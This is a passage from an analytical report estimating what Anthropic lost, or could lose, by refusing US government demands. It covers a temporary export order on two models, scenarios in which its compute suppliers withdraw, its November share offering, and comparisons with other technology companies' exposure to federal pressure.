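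The true loss must have been far smaller, because Anthropic switched off only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its older models stayed on sale, and Fable 5 had been available for just three days. The loss was about $290 million if we guess that the two new models would have brought in a quarter of sales during those 18 days, and that half of the customers who wanted them used an older Claude instead. The company's results are consistent with a modest loss. Nearly all of the shutdown fell in the second quarter, when annualized revenue was about $46 billion, almost the same as the May run rate. Sales were probably lower in April than in May, so they can hardly have collapsed in June.

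Some of the damage could have come later, if customers decided they needed a second supplier. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, according to the Romanian Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari* (2026). The AI newsletter thezvi attributed the slowdown to stronger competition from OpenAI, disappointing Claude models, complaints about how Fable 5 retained customers' data, and possibly the season. The export order may also have contributed, but nobody can say how much with so many other causes.

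A future order could cost Anthropic more. If Commerce shut down every Claude model for 18 days, Anthropic would lose about $3.3 billion in sales at its third-quarter pace and would still owe its computing suppliers.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036. Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029. The SpaceX payments will be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is more than three times the average monthly payment to Amazon.

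Suppose one of these suppliers decides its federal business matters more than Anthropic and withdraws immediately. Anthropic stops paying it and needs six months to arrange a long-term replacement. In the better case, Anthropic rents equivalent capacity at once, but for 50 percent more. The 50 percent is an assumption, because the prospectus says only that short-term capacity cost "significantly more".

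In the worse case, Anthropic finds no replacement for six months. It took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter and spent about $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, so the estimate assumes that it loses about $1.70 of revenue for each dollar of computing it loses. The estimate also spreads the Amazon minimum evenly over ten years and counts the SpaceX payments at their full rate.

| Over six months | Amazon withdraws | SpaceX withdraws |
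|---|---|---|
| Payments Anthropic would have made | $5.5 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Better case: extra cost of renting elsewhere | $2.8 billion | $9.3 billion |
| Worse case: lost revenue | $9.4 billion | $31.6 billion |
| Worse case: lost revenue minus payments saved | $3.9 billion | $13.0 billion |

The SpaceX agreement alone will nearly match what Anthropic spent on all its computing in the third quarter, about $3.3 billion a month. If SpaceX withdrew, Anthropic would mostly lose future growth rather than current sales. It could protect its customers for a while by using fewer chips to train new models, but it would then risk falling behind its rivals, which might eventually cost more than the lost sales.

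The Amazon figures are probably too low, because the estimate counts only what Amazon rents to Anthropic. Amazon also sells Claude to its own cloud customers. In 2025 Anthropic made 47 percent of its revenue through the Amazon and Google clouds combined, according to 24 Chasa. Those customers could buy directly from Anthropic instead, but large companies with existing Amazon contracts may not bother. Amazon's facilities would also be hard to replace. Anthropic warned that its other sites might not make up for the loss of one large facility, according to the Greek site Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*.

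Both suppliers would have strong reasons to keep Anthropic. SpaceX would give up about $37 billion a year by leaving, and Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. No law lets the Pentagon forbid them to rent servers to Anthropic for its commercial business. A supplier that left voluntarily might also owe Anthropic damages, depending on the contract. But Anthropic has little control over how a supplier weighs these things against its relations with Washington. SpaceX also has another reason to leave, because its subsidiary xAI sells a competing model.

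Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, well above even the worst of these estimates, so it could survive any one of the three losses. It would be in much more trouble if several happened together and frightened investors, because its plans depend on paying for far more computing than it uses now.

### The November share offering

The government could have interfered with the offering through the SEC, but apparently did not. The company submitted its first confidential draft on June 1, revised it five times before publishing it, and began trading on November 19. There is no public sign that the SEC delayed the offering for political reasons.

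Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each and raised $93.5 billion, including extra shares that the banks had an option to buy. This beat SpaceX's June record of $85.7 billion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* reported that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, each sold the banks more than $280 million of stock, so a small part of the proceeds went to insiders.

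The shares opened at $111.50 on the Nasdaq, which briefly valued the company at about $2 trillion, and closed at $97.17. The following day they were trading at $87.28, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). At that price the existing shares were worth about $1.2 trillion. The usual "fully diluted" figure, which also counts shares the company may have to issue later, was $1.6 trillion. On November 24 the shares fell to $82.78, just below the offer price.

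On November 20, the second day of trading, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was asked on CNBC whether Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk. He replied, "They're definitely supply chain risks to the Department of War", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said this was because the company's terms of service ruled out things the military needed, such as battlefield management and weapons development. Those categories are much broader than the two exceptions Amodei had defended in February. Michael attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal, as the D.C. Circuit had, and did not mention the company's public criticism.

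Blaming Michael for the fall in the share price would be a mistake. The shares had already dropped as low as $83.46 that morning, before the exchange opened. He also told investors nothing new, because the prospectus had described the designation and the appeals court's ruling. Other technology shares fell the same day. Among chip companies, Nvidia lost about 6 percent, and AMD and Marvell each lost more than 8 percent.

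Investors had other reasons to sell. Anthropic's valuation was about 40 times its revenue over the previous year. Rising interest rates threatened to make data centers more expensive, and The News International's *Anthropic stock drops after IPO as AI trade faces reality check* (2026) mentioned reports that Apple was developing a competing AI agent. SpaceX and Facebook also fell below their offer prices soon after listing, Facebook on its second day. To find out whether Michael's remarks had any effect, an analyst would have to compare Anthropic with other AI shares in the minutes around the interview, not over the whole day.

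Anthropic kept the money it had already raised, but a low share price would hurt it later, when it wanted to sell more stock or persuade engineers to accept stock as part of their pay. The offering therefore gave officials a new way to hurt the company indirectly, because a remark on television can now reach thousands of shareholders immediately. It also gave more people a stake in the company's success. Index funds, which buy every large company's shares automatically, could acquire up to 30 percent of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year, according to an estimate in The Korea Times. Officials who damaged the company would then also damage many Americans' retirement savings. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, complained that Michael had chosen a bad day to appear, with the stock "in a free fall".

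### Companies with more to lose

Anthropic had an unusually small government business when the dispute began. By contrast, SpaceX told its investors that strong relationships with federal agencies were critical to its business, and that it could lose existing and future work if those relationships deteriorated, Mint reported. The large cloud companies do not report federal sales separately, so the comparison below uses known contracts where no revenue figure exists.

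| Company | Federal business | Pending federal cases and inquiries | Licenses and permits it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Under 1% of revenue; shut out of Pentagon work | Pentagon exclusion case; FTC inquiry | None now for its models, but Commerce could restore the June order; rents most of its data centers |
| OpenAI | Pentagon agreement with a $200 million ceiling; discounted civilian sales | FTC inquiry | Chips for Abu Dhabi, where its host's approval expires in April 2027; SEC registration if it goes public |
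| Google | Pentagon AI agreement with a $200 million ceiling; a share of a military cloud contract worth up to $9 billion | Monopoly cases over search and advertising | Permits for its own data centers; chip licenses in some countries |
| Microsoft | A share of the same cloud contract | The FTC demanded details of its AI partnerships in 2024 | Permits for its own data centers; chip licenses in some countries |
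| Amazon | A share of the same cloud contract | FTC monopoly trial in February 2027 | Permits for its own data centers; chip licenses in some countries |
| Meta | Small beside its advertising business | FTC appeal over its acquisitions; dispute over its 2020 privacy settlement | Permits for its own data centers |
| SpaceX | Launches and satellite services for NASA and the military; xAI's Pentagon agreement with a $200 million ceiling | The FTC has questioned AI companies that it did not name | Launch and radio-spectrum licenses; permits for its own data centers |

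SpaceX has the most to lose. It needs federal licenses to launch its rockets and to transmit from its satellites, and the government is one of its main customers. If xAI refused a demand about military uses of its Grok models, officials could retaliate against SpaceX's rocket business, which has nothing to do with AI. SpaceX's executives would have to weigh the refusal against the possible loss of launch contracts. The government also depends on SpaceX, since it has few other ways to put large satellites into orbit, but threatening to withhold launches would endanger SpaceX's own revenue.

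Google, Microsoft and Amazon are in an intermediate position. They could lose their Pentagon contracts and still be highly profitable. But each deals with many agencies, so an angry administration could cause trouble in several places, and executives may not know which disputes are connected. Unlike Anthropic, these companies own their data centers and run the clouds on which agencies have built much of their computing. A sudden ban on all Amazon or Microsoft products would shut down much of the government's own work.

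Meta depends little on federal contracts, so a ban like the one against Anthropic would hardly affect its revenue. The administration has more leverage through the cases the FTC is still pursuing against the company.

OpenAI most resembles Anthropic. Neither has a large older business to support it, and both need outside money to pay for computing. OpenAI has indicated that it may go public next year, so it would have to persuade investors that it could handle the same risks. It also depends more than Anthropic does on approvals for chips abroad. Its July principles keep some limits on military use, which would be harder to defend in a confrontation with the Pentagon just before a share offering.

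Anthropic's own government revenue is tiny, but it gets most of what it needs to operate from companies that depend on the government. It rents servers from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, all of which have more at stake with the government than it does.

### Relations with the White House after September

In September Trump mocked Amodei on social media as a "perfect little angel". The two had dinner near the end of that month, and on September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump on internal controls and outside auditors, NDTV Profit reported. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

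These meetings are some evidence that a company can refuse one demand and still work with the administration on others. Anthropic is not known to have given up its limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons before the dinner or the accord. The General Services Administration's new discount deal followed in October.

But warmer relations with the president did not fully protect Anthropic from the rest of his administration. Michael repeated the designation seven weeks after the accord, and the government opposed Anthropic's petition for rehearing. In October, the FTC asked for testimony from Anthropic's executives. Trump could have told the Pentagon to withdraw the remaining exclusion order, but as far as anyone knows he did not. He changed his tone toward Amodei within weeks, so he could change it again.

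Anthropic may have made concessions in return for the improvement that its accounts don't show. The promises it made to the government after the June export order may be one example, though it may have had its own reasons for making them. A company with an unresolved dispute over one demand still has a strong incentive to be generous about the next. If officials get cooperation they would not otherwise have received, that cooperation is part of what the company loses by refusing, even though no money changes hands.

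### Three views of whether refusal is affordable

David Linthicum, a technology analyst, thought Anthropic was hurting itself most by fighting the federal government. He told Fortune (2026) in June that the two sides would settle their dispute over Fable 5, "and then in six weeks it'll happen again". He expected the uncertainty to have a "chilling effect" on research, make OpenAI hesitate before releasing its next model, and drive foreign customers toward suppliers in their own countries.

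His reasoning supports the view that refusal is unaffordable because the indirect costs have no limit. A company can calculate what a government contract is worth, but it cannot know in advance whether officials will stop at ending the contract or may also target its products, suppliers and employees' visas. Even a small chance of a very large loss can outweigh the certain loss of a contract. For instance, in the worse case above, a 5 percent chance of losing SpaceX's capacity has an expected cost of $650 million, more than Anthropic earns from the whole government in a year. The 5 percent is invented, and a cautious board might worry that the chance is higher.

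Most of the feared losses have not happened, which weakens this view. No second export order against Anthropic had become public by late November, five months after Linthicum's prediction. No major supplier is known to have left. A judge blocked the ban on commercial dealings within four weeks. Officials also face criticism when they use their strongest powers, as the Commerce Department did when cybersecurity experts complained that it had taken away their tools. The losses may be unlimited in theory, but courts, customers and other officials have so far limited them.

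Others think companies can afford to refuse because commercial demand far exceeds federal spending, and the first estimate above strongly supports this view. Judge Katsas reasoned somewhat similarly when he cited the company's rising valuation. Investors who bought $93.5 billion of its shares had access to the warnings, so they evidently thought it could withstand the dispute. When the shares fell, Robert Pavlik, a portfolio manager, told The Korea Times that he did not think investors saw anything wrong with the company, its management or its business.

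That argument holds for a contract ban but not for an order like the one in June. Strong demand for Fable 5 did not help while Anthropic could not legally sell it to much of the world. Investors also bought their shares while Lin's injunction was protecting the company. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had $20.3 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Business Today, and it raised another $30 billion just before the Pentagon's ultimatum. A younger company with only a few months' money left would have faced the same threats with no time to sue.

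The third view is that a company can withstand the consequences of refusing only if the government also needs it. The best evidence for this view is how officials have behaved. The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran after banning it, and Commerce let more than 100 institutions use Mythos 5 before it lifted the export order. In May, Michael himself told CNBC that an earlier Mythos model was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and repair software flaws. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon and remain welcome elsewhere partly because it offered capabilities that other agencies wanted and could not easily get from anyone else.

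The government's need for Anthropic's models protected the company only partly. It did not prevent the ban, and by October the Pentagon had replaced Claude. A company's importance also depends on how far behind its rivals are, which can change within months. If another developer had offered a model in June that was equally good at finding software flaws, Commerce would have had less reason to let Mythos 5 back into use so soon. The need can also work against the company, because an agency that considers a model essential has more reason to demand control over it, as Hegseth did when he threatened to use the Defense Production Act.
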